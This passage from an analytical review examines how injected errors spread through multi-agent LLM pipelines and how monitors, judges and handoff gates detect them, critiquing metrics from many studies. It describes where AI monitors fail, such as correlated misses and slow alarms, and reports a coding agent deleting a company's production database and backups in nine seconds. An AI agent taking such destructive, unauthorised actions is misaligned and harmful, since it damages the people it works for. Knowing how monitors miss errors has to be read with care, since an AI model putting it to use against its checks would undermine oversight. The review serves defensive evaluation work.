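The 17.2 figure also can't be a ratio of failure rates on these tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which cites both figures, defines amplification as the probability that the team fails divided by the probability that a single agent fails. It shows that this ratio can't exceed *n* for *n* independent agents on separate subtasks, so a ratio of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. A single agent would also have to fail less than 6% of the time, because a team can't fail more than 100% of the time. Kim and colleagues'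 tasks were much harder. They found that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time, which implies that many of their single agents succeeded less often than that.

Jamshidi and colleagues use the same term for another ratio, the factual inconsistency of the last agent's output divided by that of the first. Inconsistency fell along their three-agent chains, giving a factor of 0.644. Factual accuracy, which they scored separately, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed some true content along with the false.

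| Measure | What it counts or compares | Follows a planted error? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Downstream agents that adopt the error | Yes |
| Coverage, Xie and colleagues | Share of all agents with the error, including the one where it entered | Yes |
| Susceptibility, Yu and colleagues | Change in the final output relative to the planted change | Yes, through the change it causes |
| Amplification, Kim and colleagues | How much a team multiplies errors in the records of its runs | No |
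| Amplification, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* | A team's failure probability relative to a single agent's | No |
| Amplification, Jamshidi and colleagues | Inconsistency of the last output relative to the first | No |

The factors from Kim and colleagues are still useful for choosing between kinds of team. The difference between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests that a coordinator checking the agents' work catches many errors before they reach the result. But neither factor can be compared with a reach of 2.5 or a coverage of 0.92, or used to identify which agent let an error through.

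No published method appears to support the often repeated claim that one compromised agent poisoned 87% of downstream decisions within four hours. CyborgNinja1's *87% Compromised in 4 Hours* attributes the claim to the company Obsidian Security.

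## How long does an error go undetected?

An error can go undetected for a long time because the evidence against it is missing or because nothing uses that evidence, the same two reasons an error gets past an agent. A better detector helps only when there is evidence to use. An experimenter should therefore record when the error enters, when evidence against it becomes visible, when something flags it, and when something acts on the flag.

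*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes a run in which an error produced no visible evidence until many steps later. At step 2, the agent tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent began building a website in the wrong folder. The first evidence appeared at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository. A monitor that raised the alarm then would have a time-to-detection of 21 steps, even though it responded to the evidence immediately. To shorten the delay, the pipeline would need a check that produces evidence sooner, such as checking the agent's current folder after each move.

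*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Its screen revealed the mistake twice, but the agent did not use that evidence. A monitor reading the same screens could have caught the mistake.

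The injection log shows when the error entered, and the pipeline's logs can show when flags and responses occurred. To find when evidence of the error became visible, the experimenter has to compare the error with everything each agent and check had read at each point. In Singh and Pawar's Boeing example, the evidence never becomes visible, because no agent after the Researcher reads the filing. The time between flag and response should be recorded separately.

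### Which clock to use

| Clock | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hops | How many handoffs did the error cross? | An agent may take one step or fifty between handoffs |
| Agent steps | How much work could build on the error? | Reading a file counts the same as sending a payment |
| Tokens | How much computing did the pipeline spend after the error? | Wordy models score worse |
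| Wall time | Could a person have stepped in? | Depends on the speed of models and tools |
| Irreversible actions | How much harm came too early to prevent? | Always zero if the test has no such actions |

The run with the renamed account lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions. Only two of those actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and both came before the long wait. Flagging the error halfway through would have saved about 11 minutes but prevented neither change.

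Harm can also come faster than any person could respond. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The founder said it took a single call to the cloud provider, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A ten-second detection delay would seem short, but a monitor with that delay would have flagged the call only after the deletion was complete.

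A fast pipeline can do more damage in less time. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) timed five debugging runs by an agent using gpt-5.4-mini, a small, fast model, and found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions. At that pace, a monitor that takes 15 seconds to flag an error lets about ten actions through. If a pipeline instead waits five minutes for human approval before each action, a monitor that takes ten minutes, 40 times as long, lets only two through.

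Wall time also varies for reasons unrelated to the detector. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delaying one model call by one second lengthened runs of ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents, by a mean of 48 seconds, and delaying one handoff by one second lengthened them by a mean of 59 seconds. The median increases were 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very long runs must account for much of the increase in the means. Retries can also add seconds and steps before the detector flags the error, without carrying the error across another handoff.

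Whether a monitor measures time in seconds or in actions can determine whether it works. Some monitors keep a score that rises with each sign of trouble and fades over time. Modgil replayed records of 20 coding-agent runs through such a monitor, changing only the time between actions. With gaps of a second or less, the score crossed the alarm threshold in every run and stayed above it, so the alarm was almost constant. With 60-second gaps, the score crossed the threshold in one run, and with gaps of 150 seconds or more it never did. A monitor whose score faded by a fixed amount per action gave the same alarms regardless of the gap.

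No single measure of delay suits every question, but hops and harmful actions are the most useful pair for a pipeline. Counting hops shows which handoff needs a check, and counting harmful actions shows whether the check would come in time. To count harmful actions, the experimenter has to list them beforehand and include simulated versions in the task. Existing collections of runs may contain none. Wang and colleagues found no lasting effect on an outside system in any of the 95 failed runs they studied.

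### Errors that nothing detects

In the earlier worked example, a monitor on a chain of five agents flagged 45 of 100 injected errors. The table shows the cumulative number of detections after each hop.

| Hop | First flags at this hop | Flagged so far | Still unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 4 | 0 | 45% | 55% |

The median time to detection among the 45 flagged errors is one hop. Over all 100 runs, the median is undefined because the monitor flags fewer than half of the errors. The third column is the cumulative detection curve, which shows both how quickly the monitor catches errors and how many it misses. It rises quickly and levels off at 45%.

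Statisticians call the 55 unflagged runs censored, because observation ended before any flag. Dropping these runs can make a worse detector look faster. Suppose a second monitor catches the same 45 errors at the same hops and another 30 at the fourth hop. Its mean delay over detected errors is 2.47 hops, compared with 1.44 for the first monitor, so it looks slower even though it has caught at least as many errors by every hop.

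One remedy is to count every undetected error as lasting the full four hops and then take the average, called a restricted mean. Both monitors then leave an error undetected for an average of 2.85 hops, because the second monitor's extra detections come only at the last hop. The restricted mean treats a flag at the last hop the same as no flag, so it should be reported with the share of errors detected.

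*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) uses an early intervention rate, which is the share of *detected* errors that a monitor flags within a set number of steps. Multiplying this rate by the share of all errors detected combines speed with coverage, giving the share of all errors caught early. In the worked example, the monitor flags 30 of its 45 detected errors within one hop, a rate of 67%. Multiplying that by the 45% of all errors it detects gives 30%, the first value on the curve.

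Felicia and colleagues define an average delay in which an alarm raised before the error has a negative delay. A monitor that fires three steps early in half its runs and three steps late in the other half would have an average delay of zero. They treat negative delays as a warning sign, since an alarm raised before the error exists is a false alarm.

### Runs that end early

Counting is enough if every run passes through the same number of handoffs. If some runs end early for reasons other than detection, the experimenter may need a survival estimate, where "survival" means that the error stays undetected, whether or not it is still in the text.

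Suppose the monitor flags 30 errors at the first hop, 10 at the second and 5 at the third, as before, but an unrelated server failure ends 20 of the 100 runs just after the first hop, with their errors still unflagged. Counting those 20 runs as misses gives a detection rate of 45%, which is too low because the monitor might have caught some of their errors later. Excluding them gives 45/80, or 56%, which is too high because it removes only runs whose errors the monitor missed at the first hop.

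The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each run for as long as it lasted. At each hop *j*, it takes the number of runs still under observation, *n*<sub>j</sub>, and the number flagged there, *d*<sub>j</sub>. The estimated share still undetected after hop *t* is the product, over all hops up to *t*, of the shares that were missed:

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*<sub>j</sub>/*n*<sub>j</sub>).

The monitor flags 30 of 100 runs at the first hop, 10 of the remaining 50 at the second, 5 of 40 at the third and none of 35 at the fourth. The estimated share still undetected after four hops is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.875 × 1, or 0.49, so the monitor would have caught about 51%.

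Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, applied this method to detectors that monitor a data stream for a change. They proved that averaging only the detected delays underestimates the average delay when some sequences end before detection. The area under the Kaplan–Meier curve is closer to the true average, but it is also too low if some detections would come after the longest sequence ends. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applied the same kind of curve to language-model agents to measure how many of 20 steps an agent lasts before it ends its own run.

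The estimate assumes that runs that ended early would have been just as likely to be flagged later as the runs that continued. This assumption fits a random server failure but not a crash caused by the false value, since a value that crashes a program might also have been easy to flag. Miyagawa and Ebihara warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when endings depend on detection in this way, or when very many runs end early.

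An experimenter should also decide whether to count a run that finishes without a flag as a miss or as censored, meaning that observation ended before the error was caught. To measure how many errors the pipeline catches before it delivers a report, the experimenter should count these runs as misses. A Kaplan–Meier estimate that treats them as censored instead shows how many errors the monitor might have caught if the pipeline had kept going, which is useful for comparing monitors tested on runs of different lengths.

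### A detector that is fast but misses half

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested several monitors on 2,823 agent runs. The agents ran in LangGraph, AutoGen and a custom-built framework, using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash or one of two sizes of Qwen2.5, all small or older models by late 2026. The injected failures included corrupted content, repeated loops, cascades of tool errors and drift away from the goal. The paper's introduction counts 770 runs with real tools, but a later section describes all the runs as using real tools, so it is unclear how realistic the rest were.

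A simple rule detected errors fastest. Each tool can return results only in certain shapes, such as a table with particular fields, and the rule flags any result that fits none of them. It flagged 46% of the runs with corrupted content and 44% of the looping runs, but missed every other kind of injected failure. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. In 215 of 218 flagged runs, which seem to include both corruption and looping, the rule caught the error within one step.

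The detection curve for corrupted content therefore rises to about 46% almost at once and then stays flat. The median delay among detected errors is at most one step, but there is no median over all the corrupted runs because fewer than half of the errors are detected, as in the five-agent example. Detection is fast because the rule examines each result when it arrives, so it usually flags a malformed result immediately or never. Waiting longer won't help it catch a result that has the right shape but a wrong number.

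The rule raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.16%, provided future runs resemble these. That makes the rule worth adding to a pipeline even though it misses more than half of the corruption.

Dubey's main statistical monitor works differently. It learns from healthy runs to predict measurements of each step, such as the content of the text, the model's uncertainty and the tools it calls. It then adds up how far the actual steps depart from its predictions:

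*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *z*<sub>t</sub> − κ).

Here *z*<sub>t</sub> is how unusual step *t* is compared with healthy runs, and κ is an allowance for normal variation. The monitor raises an alarm when *S*<sub>t</sub> crosses a threshold. Adding up small departures helps it detect slow changes, but this takes several steps. Its detection rate was higher than that of a monitor that judged each step separately, by 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the error and by 40 points when at least nine did.

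Run length is a serious confounder when comparing detection rates. In matching sets of runs, the statistical monitor detected 57% of failures with Qwen but only 38% with Gemini. The Gemini runs ended a median of four steps after the error, compared with eight for the Qwen runs. Among runs of similar length, the monitor detected 56% of failures with Qwen and 53% with Gemini. On runs collected by another project, where 61% of failures ended within three steps of the error, it caught 4.8% of failures. Dubey had set the monitor's threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of healthy runs, so at this setting it did no better than chance on those runs.

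The monitor also has to learn what a healthy run looks like for each deployment. When Dubey trained it on Qwen runs and used it on Llama runs, it could barely tell failures from healthy runs and raised false alarms in 75% of the healthy ones. It caught only 0% to 20% of wrong documents, depending on the dataset. None of the monitors can detect a wrong but plausible number from the run's own measurements, and they did poorly on the few failures that arose naturally.

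Two more of Dubey's checks show why the share of errors detected also isn't enough by itself. One recalculates the final total from the tool results, and the other confirms that the agent made every required tool call. On 120 new runs, they caught 93% of failures with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. But the recalculation can't flag an error until the agent states its final total, so the error can persist through nearly the whole run. That is soon enough if a person is about to read the answer, but too late if the agent has already placed an order.

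Dubey also tested whether acting on the flag corrects the error. When a check failed, the software returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and told it which check had failed. This led to a correct answer in 45% of 55 flagged wrong runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again from the same point.

### Which faults are visible in a trace

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which faults language models could recognise from a trace, which is a record of a run's messages, tool calls, timings and errors. They injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications, including a database assistant and a book writer, and produced 250 faulty traces and 25 clean ones. Five models read each finished trace and ranked the possible faults, with "no fault" as an eleventh option.

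The table gives the lowest and highest number of traces, out of 25, for which a model ranked the right fault among its top three. Random guessing would be right for about 7.

| Fault | Correct among top three, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 23–25 |
| Handoff times out | 6–23 |
| Handoff takes 15 seconds longer | 7–13 |
| Tool takes 15 seconds longer | 0–11 |
| Tool returns corrupted content | 0–5 |
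| Guardrail wrongly approves a request | 0–1 |

An exception is easy to recognise because the software labels it as an error. The trace records how long a delayed step took, but a reader can't recognise the delay without knowing how long the step normally takes. Delayed handoffs are especially hard to judge because their duration includes the next agent's work, which varies from run to run. Corrupted content may leave no unusual status or timing, so a reader needs to know what the content should have been to recognise it.

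Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by also giving the models a clean trace of the same task. Recognition of slow tools rose by 35 percentage points for Qwen3-14B, but recognition of corrupted content fell by 5 to 15 points across the models tested, because a plausible wrong output looked like ordinary variation. The clean trace didn't help with the guardrail fault either, since a wrongful approval looks the same as a proper one.

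These figures may understate how often the models noticed a problem, because a model that noticed one but named the wrong fault got no credit. The models also read shortened traces that included only the beginning of each output, which may have hidden some corruption. However, the strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was no more accurate overall at identifying faults when it read the full traces.

The test doesn't measure time-to-detection, because the models saw each run only after it had ended. It does suggest that a monitor with the same kind of information would struggle to detect false content during a run, when less of that information is available. An ordinary program that compares each step with its usual duration might detect delays better than any of these models. To catch false content, the pipeline needs to consult an independent source early, because Singh and Pawar found that false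 figures became harder to detect as later agents built them into a narrative.

### The minimum to report

To show what share of errors was detected, a study should report how many injected errors reached their target and how many of those were flagged, separately for each type of error. An average over exceptions and false figures would mostly reflect how many of each the experimenter chose to inject.

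A study should report the distribution of delays as a cumulative detection curve, in hops or steps, with the number of runs still under observation at each point. If the curve never reaches 50%, the median should be given as "not reached". The study should also report the number of harmful actions that came before the flag, and how many runs ended early and why. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that intervened, on average, 32% of the way through a run. That figure doesn't measure the delay, because it counts from the start of the run, not from the error.

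A monitor that flags every message detects every error in one hop, but it also raises false alarms on every clean run. The monitor for coding agents caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct, but its lift was only 1.02. Lift is normally the failure rate among flagged runs divided by the rate among all runs, so an alarm was almost no help in predicting whether a run would fail. At a stricter setting, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures.

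Longer runs are also more likely to contain a false alarm. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, it will raise at least one in about 4% of clean four-step runs and 63% of clean hundred-step runs. The report should therefore give the length of the clean runs beside the false-alarm rate, and count alarms before the injection as false alarms.

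## Does it matter where the checks stand?

Singh and Pawar conclude from their financial reports that the timing of a pipeline's checks matters more than whether it has any. In their experiment, 58.4% of the injected errors survived with a check after the last agent and 16.2% survived with checks at every handoff, a difference far too large to be chance. But the checks at the handoffs could correct the text and the check at the end couldn't, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from placement.

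### One figure through four agents

The argument for early checks is that an error gets harder to check as agents rework it. In the Boeing example, anyone with the filing can check the Researcher's $71.2 billion by looking up one number. To check the Analyst's 8.3% rise, a reader has to find both years' costs and redo the calculation, and the Writer's supply-chain explanation adds a claim about causes. Singh and Pawar call the error's successive states raw fact, derived, narrative and, once the Reviewer has approved the text, invisible. They argue that each change is nearly irreversible because it destroys the information needed to check the original claim.

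Their own example doesn't quite support this. In the Writer's version, costs rise 8.3% "to $71.2B", so the raw number is still in the text. A final check could compare that number with the filing, if the checker had the filing, which the Reviewer doesn't. But the error does get harder to correct. At the first handoff, a correction changes one number. By the end, it also has to change the percentage and remove an explanation for a rise that may not have happened.

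The Boeing error, at 12.8% above the true value, is also smaller than any dollar error in the experiment. The program that planted the errors shifted dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

### Do errors become harder to detect?

In the first experiment, all four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and two detectors examined each agent's output. One was a GPT-4o judge that was told to act as a financial auditor and flag suspicious claims, but was not shown the correct figures. The other was a program that compared the numbers in the output, with a 1% tolerance, against the benchmark's answers, its supporting evidence and the Researcher's text before the alteration.

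| Output examined | GPT-4o judge | Numeric matcher | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar interpret the falling percentages as a loss of detectability, but the percentages could also fall because errors dropped out of the text. Each percentage is a share of all 346 injected errors, including any that were no longer there to detect.

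The paper doesn't report how many false figures remained at each stage of this pipeline, but it does for the third experiment, where the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without checks, 96.8% of the false figures were in the Researcher's output, 92.2% in the Analyst's, 65.9% in the Writer's and 60.7% in the Reviewer's. If the GPT-4o-mini pipeline had lost figures at the same rate, errors would have become easier to detect at the later stage, with the judge finding 74% of those still present in the Researcher's output and 84% of those still present in the Reviewer's.

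However, the two pipelines can't have been that similar. The two detectors together found 76.3% of the errors in the Reviewer's output, so more than 60.7% must still have been there. This assumes that a detector gets credit only for flagging a false figure in the text, not something derived from it. On that assumption, between 76.3% and 100% of the errors reached the Reviewer's output, and the judge found between 51% and 67% of those, compared with 72% at the first stage, where every error was present. Its detection rate therefore fell by between 5 and 21 percentage points. The published drop of 21.1 points is the top of that range.

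The paper also counts 82 errors (23.7%) as surviving undetected in the final output. Neither detector found them there, but some may no longer have been in the report. The claim that every error was detectable at the first stage is also slightly too strong, because both detectors missed 8 errors there that at least one caught later. In all, the appendix lists 30 errors that both detectors missed at one stage and at least one caught later, which is hard to reconcile with near-irreversible loss.

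### How much does a better judge help?

The second experiment compared models as judges of the Researcher's output, where the errors were still raw numbers. None of the models had the filings. GPT-4o's result comes from the first experiment.

| Judge | All errors | Dollar amounts | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4% | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
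| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 69.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% | 85.6% | 98.0% |

Errors in percentages are easier to catch because a few extra points on a small profit margin look odd, while a 20% increase in a large company's costs often doesn't. Singh and Pawar call the limit on detection structural because a judge without the source can only check whether a number is plausible, and many wrong numbers are. That is right in principle, but results from five models don't establish where the limit is. A larger model may have memorized the real figures from public filings, which would let it catch a plausible error without access to the source.

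The paper also projects that Qwen would detect only 60% to 65% of the errors in the final report. No one tested this projection, which applies GPT-4o's decline to Qwen. Part of that decline may come from errors that were no longer in the text.

A more basic problem is that the paper reports no false-alarm rate for the judges, and without one the detection rates mean little.

### Gates at every handoff

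A gate is a check at a handoff that can flag, correct or block a message before the next agent reads it. In the third experiment, Singh and Pawar put a gate at each of the three handoffs. Each gate was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with reference values, allowing a 2% difference. When a figure failed, the gate marked it as wrong and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected value. In a second condition, the same program ran only once, after the Reviewer. A third condition had no check.

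| Measure | No check | Check after the last agent | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected errors surviving | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Errors flagged while an agent could still respond | 0% | 0% | 76.9% |
| Reports free of injected errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates left 96 of the 140 reports free of injected errors, compared with 28 for the end check, and together added about 0.9 seconds to a run. For a reader who depends on the numbers, that is a large gain for very little added time.

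The pipeline with gates corrected 54.0% of errors and the pipeline with no check corrected 26.6%, so the gates added only about 27 points. The paper doesn't explain how errors were corrected without a check. Perhaps the Researcher's text often gave the same figure twice and the experimenters altered only one copy.

The gates' effect on quality is also uncertain. Singh and Pawar report a drop of 0.51 relative to the end check. Relative to no check, the drop is 0.23, which is smaller than the 0.28 difference between the end-check and no-check conditions, neither of which had a check that could affect the report. The score also measures only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on the false $71.2 billion can score higher than an accurate one that is missing the figure.

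The reported false-positive rate of 0.4% is 1 of 266 interventions, so it is the share of flags that were wrong. A false-positive rate is normally the share of correct items that a check flags, and calculating it would require the number of correct figures that the gates examined. The 266 interventions also match the number of injected errors that the gates caught, so the count may leave out false alarms on other figures. Running the gates on clean reports would show how often they flag correct figures.

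### Placement was not the only difference

Singh and Pawar compared three gates with one end check, and only the gates could pass on a correction. Placement was therefore one of three variables that changed, though they describe it as the only one.

An end check that could correct errors might have done much better. In the first experiment, the numeric matcher found 67.1% of all injected errors in the Reviewer's output, which is between 67% and 88% of those still present, on the same assumption as before. If the matcher had found the same share of surviving errors in the unchecked Gemini pipeline, and a repair step had removed them, survival would have fallen from 60.7% to between 7% and 20%. The gates' 16.2% lies inside that range. This estimate is rough because it combines two pipelines and assumes that every repair works, but the data don't rule out a late check performing as well as early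 ones by this measure.

Repairs often fail in practice. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to see whether problems were detected and how the systems responded. Something flagged a problem in 29 of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the system made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind the problem. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample would have missed most successful repairs because it contained only failed runs.

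The gates had another advantage because they were given reference values. The matcher in the first experiment had access to the Researcher's text from before the alteration, and the gates seem to have used the same references with a looser tolerance. No deployed pipeline has an error-free copy of its own output. Many do have the source document, because an agent has just read it. A gate after the Researcher could therefore check figures against the filing, but it would have to find the right line, year and unit, and it would probably catch fewer errors than a gate given the correct values.

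If late checks fail because they lack the source, giving them the source should help. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) tested a version of this by showing language-model verifiers completed agent runs in full, then in a shortened form, and then with the hidden details restored. The run stayed the same, so any difference in judgment came from what the verifier was shown or from variation in its answers.

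Of the judgments that were correct with the full record, 31.0% became wrong or unusable when a single summary action replaced several detailed ones. The loss was 30.9% when another agent's work was hidden behind its result and 20.3% when earlier history was missing. The hidden-work case is close to the Reviewer's position. Restoring the details recovered 85.5% of the lost judgments, which counts against the idea that later stages destroy the evidence. If the pipeline keeps its records and passes them on, a late check can use them. Microsoft's *VeriTrail* addresses the related problem of tracing unsupported content back through the steps of a workflow.

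### What the escape probabilities measure

The strongest argument for placing checks early comes from Singh and Pawar's "escape probabilities". They report that 24.6% of errors escape the gate after the Researcher, 48.3% escape the gate after the Analyst, and 89.3% escape the gate after the Writer. They recommend spending on the Researcher's gate first, and consider the Writer's gate economically unjustified when resources are tight.

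The calculation behind these figures counts an error as missed by the last gate even if an earlier gate had already removed it. The last gate, which follows the Writer, flagged 10.7% of errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.5% to 13.9%. An interval that narrow fits a sample of all 346 errors, but only 24.6% of them, about 85, were still in the text that this gate read. A sample of 85 would have given an interval of about 4% to 17%.

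Dividing each detection rate by the share of errors still present gives a different picture:

| Gate after | Flagged, of all 346 | Still present in the text | Flagged, of those present | Published escape rate | Recalculated escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% | 24.6% | 22% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% | 48.3% | 26% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% | 89.3% | 57% |

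The gate after the Analyst was almost as good at finding errors as the one after the Researcher. The gate after the Writer was worse, but it still found 43% of the errors that reached it. This may be because errors are harder to match once numbers have been turned into narrative, or because the errors left by then were the ones this kind of program can't recognise at any stage. Planting new errors directly in the Writer's text would distinguish between these explanations.

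The presence figures also make it less certain which gate helped most. The gate after the Researcher flagged 261 errors and missed 85, yet about 243 false figures were still in the Analyst's text, so at least 158 of the flagged figures must have appeared there anyway. The Analyst may have ignored those warnings, or it may have quoted the false figure next to the correct one, which a program that matches numbers can't distinguish from adopting the false one.

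| Handoff | False figures carried over, no check | False figures carried over, with gates |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to Analyst | 95% | 73% |
| Analyst to Writer | 71% | 35% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 92% | 66% |

By this measure, the largest reduction came between the Analyst and the Writer. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the gate after the Researcher is worth more than the other two combined. But the early warning may have had a delayed effect. If the Analyst wrote "$71.2 billion, corrected to $63.1 billion", the Writer could have dropped the false figure without any further warning. No run used only the gate after the Researcher, so the data can't show its effect without the others.

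The experiment also favoured early gates by planting every error in the Researcher's output, where the gate after the Researcher could check for all of them. That gate can't catch a mistake that the Analyst makes later. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how to distribute checks. In the model, a check can intercept an inherited error but can't repair one that an agent makes afterwards, so even perfect checks of incoming work leave some errors. For a similar reason, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) recommends an independent final check even where earlier checks reject faulty steps.

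### Gates that miss the same errors

Singh and Pawar model the pipeline as a Markov process, in which what happens at each handoff depends only on the error's current state and not on how it got there. To predict survival, they multiply the three escape probabilities:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106.

They compare this 10.6% with the measured survival of 16.2% and attribute the gap to reformatted numbers, rounding and changed units. But the product predicts how many errors get past every gate, not how many survive. An error that no gate flags can still drop out when an agent summarises the text. The 10.6% should instead be compared with the share of errors that no gate flagged, which was 23.1% (80 of 346), more than twice the prediction.

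The formula fails because the gates tended to miss the same errors. The gate after the Researcher missed 85, and the other two together caught only 5 of those. The earlier gate had already flagged almost everything else they flagged. This overlap is unsurprising, since all three gates ran the same program with the same references. If the program couldn't match "71200" to "$71.2B" at one handoff, it would probably fail at the next one too.

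So adding a fourth identical gate would probably catch few new errors, although repeating a warning may persuade an agent that ignored it before. If the 80 unflagged errors survived at the same rate as errors in the unchecked pipeline, about 49 of them reached the final report, out of 56 surviving errors in total. On this estimate, the program never recognised most of the surviving errors, and reducing their number requires a different kind of check.

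Different language models can miss the same errors. The appendix to Singh and Pawar shows which errors each pair of judges missed in the second experiment. Gemini missed 95 errors and DeepSeek missed 84. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 23, but they shared 45. Gemini and Qwen shared 30, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Some alterations were presumably plausible enough to fool any judge that didn't have the filing.

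Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a stronger version of this with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. The panel was statistically equivalent to about two independent judges. Items that people also found difficult explained only a small part of the shortfall from nine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer, so upgrading every judge could make their errors more similar.

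There is some evidence on the other side. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that three leading models' errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Whether this is close to independence depends on how often the judges were wrong. If overlap means the shared errors as a share of all errors that either judge made, two independent judges would overlap by about 5% if each was wrong 10% of the time, and by about 18% if each was wrong 30% of the time.

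In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested different reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

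Two checks that work in different ways may be a better choice than two of the same kind. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested combinations of checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language-model judges both missed 5.2% of the actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of fixed rules and a judge both missed 1.3%, close to the expected 1.4%. In the financial pipeline, the equivalent would be a numeric comparison with the filing, followed by a judge that reads the filing and checks whether the narrative follows from it.

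### An experiment that would isolate placement

The financial experiment supports checking figures against the source before other agents build on them, as long as an agent can use the correction. It also shows that a check at the end doesn't improve the report if nobody acts on what it finds, although it could still warn a reader. A final reviewer that can correct the report but has no source isn't much better, because it can judge only whether the report is plausible and consistent. It is still unknown how well a late check would work with both the source and the power to correct.

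An experimenter could test this by placing a single check after the Researcher, the Analyst, the Writer or the Reviewer. At each position, the check would either have the filing or not, and would either correct errors or only log them. That makes 16 combinations, plus a condition with no check. The same program or model would do the checking in every case. Without the filing, it could remove a suspicious figure but couldn't supply the right one.

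The eight logging conditions don't need separate runs, because logging never changes the text. The experimenter can apply all eight checks to the saved outputs of the unchecked runs. As in Sheshanarayana and Goli, the text stays fixed, so differences between checks with and without the filing can't come from one set of reports being easier than another. Each of the eight correcting conditions needs new runs. With 140 questions and three repeats, the whole design needs 3,780 pipeline runs, not counting any clean runs to measure false alarms.

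An inspector's benefit can come from what it sees, so *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) compares inspectors with and without access to the source. It points out that the inspector in the experiment by Huang and colleagues always received the chat history, so that experiment couldn't separate the effect of adding an inspector from the effect of showing it the problem.

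A late correction needs extra work, because the check after the Reviewer would have to return the report to the Writer and perhaps to the Analyst. A fair comparison therefore gives every condition the same total budget. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which models when teams of agents help, does this by counting the check and one retry against the same budget as the agent's own work. Early checks may be better mainly because they require less work, which would still be a good reason to use them.

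The experimenter should also record which errors were fixable at each position. Before any agent is tested, *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for error recovery, labels each error by whether a fix has worked, is impossible or is unknown. Without such labels, a failed repair could mean either that the agent ignored the correction or that no available action could have fixed the error.

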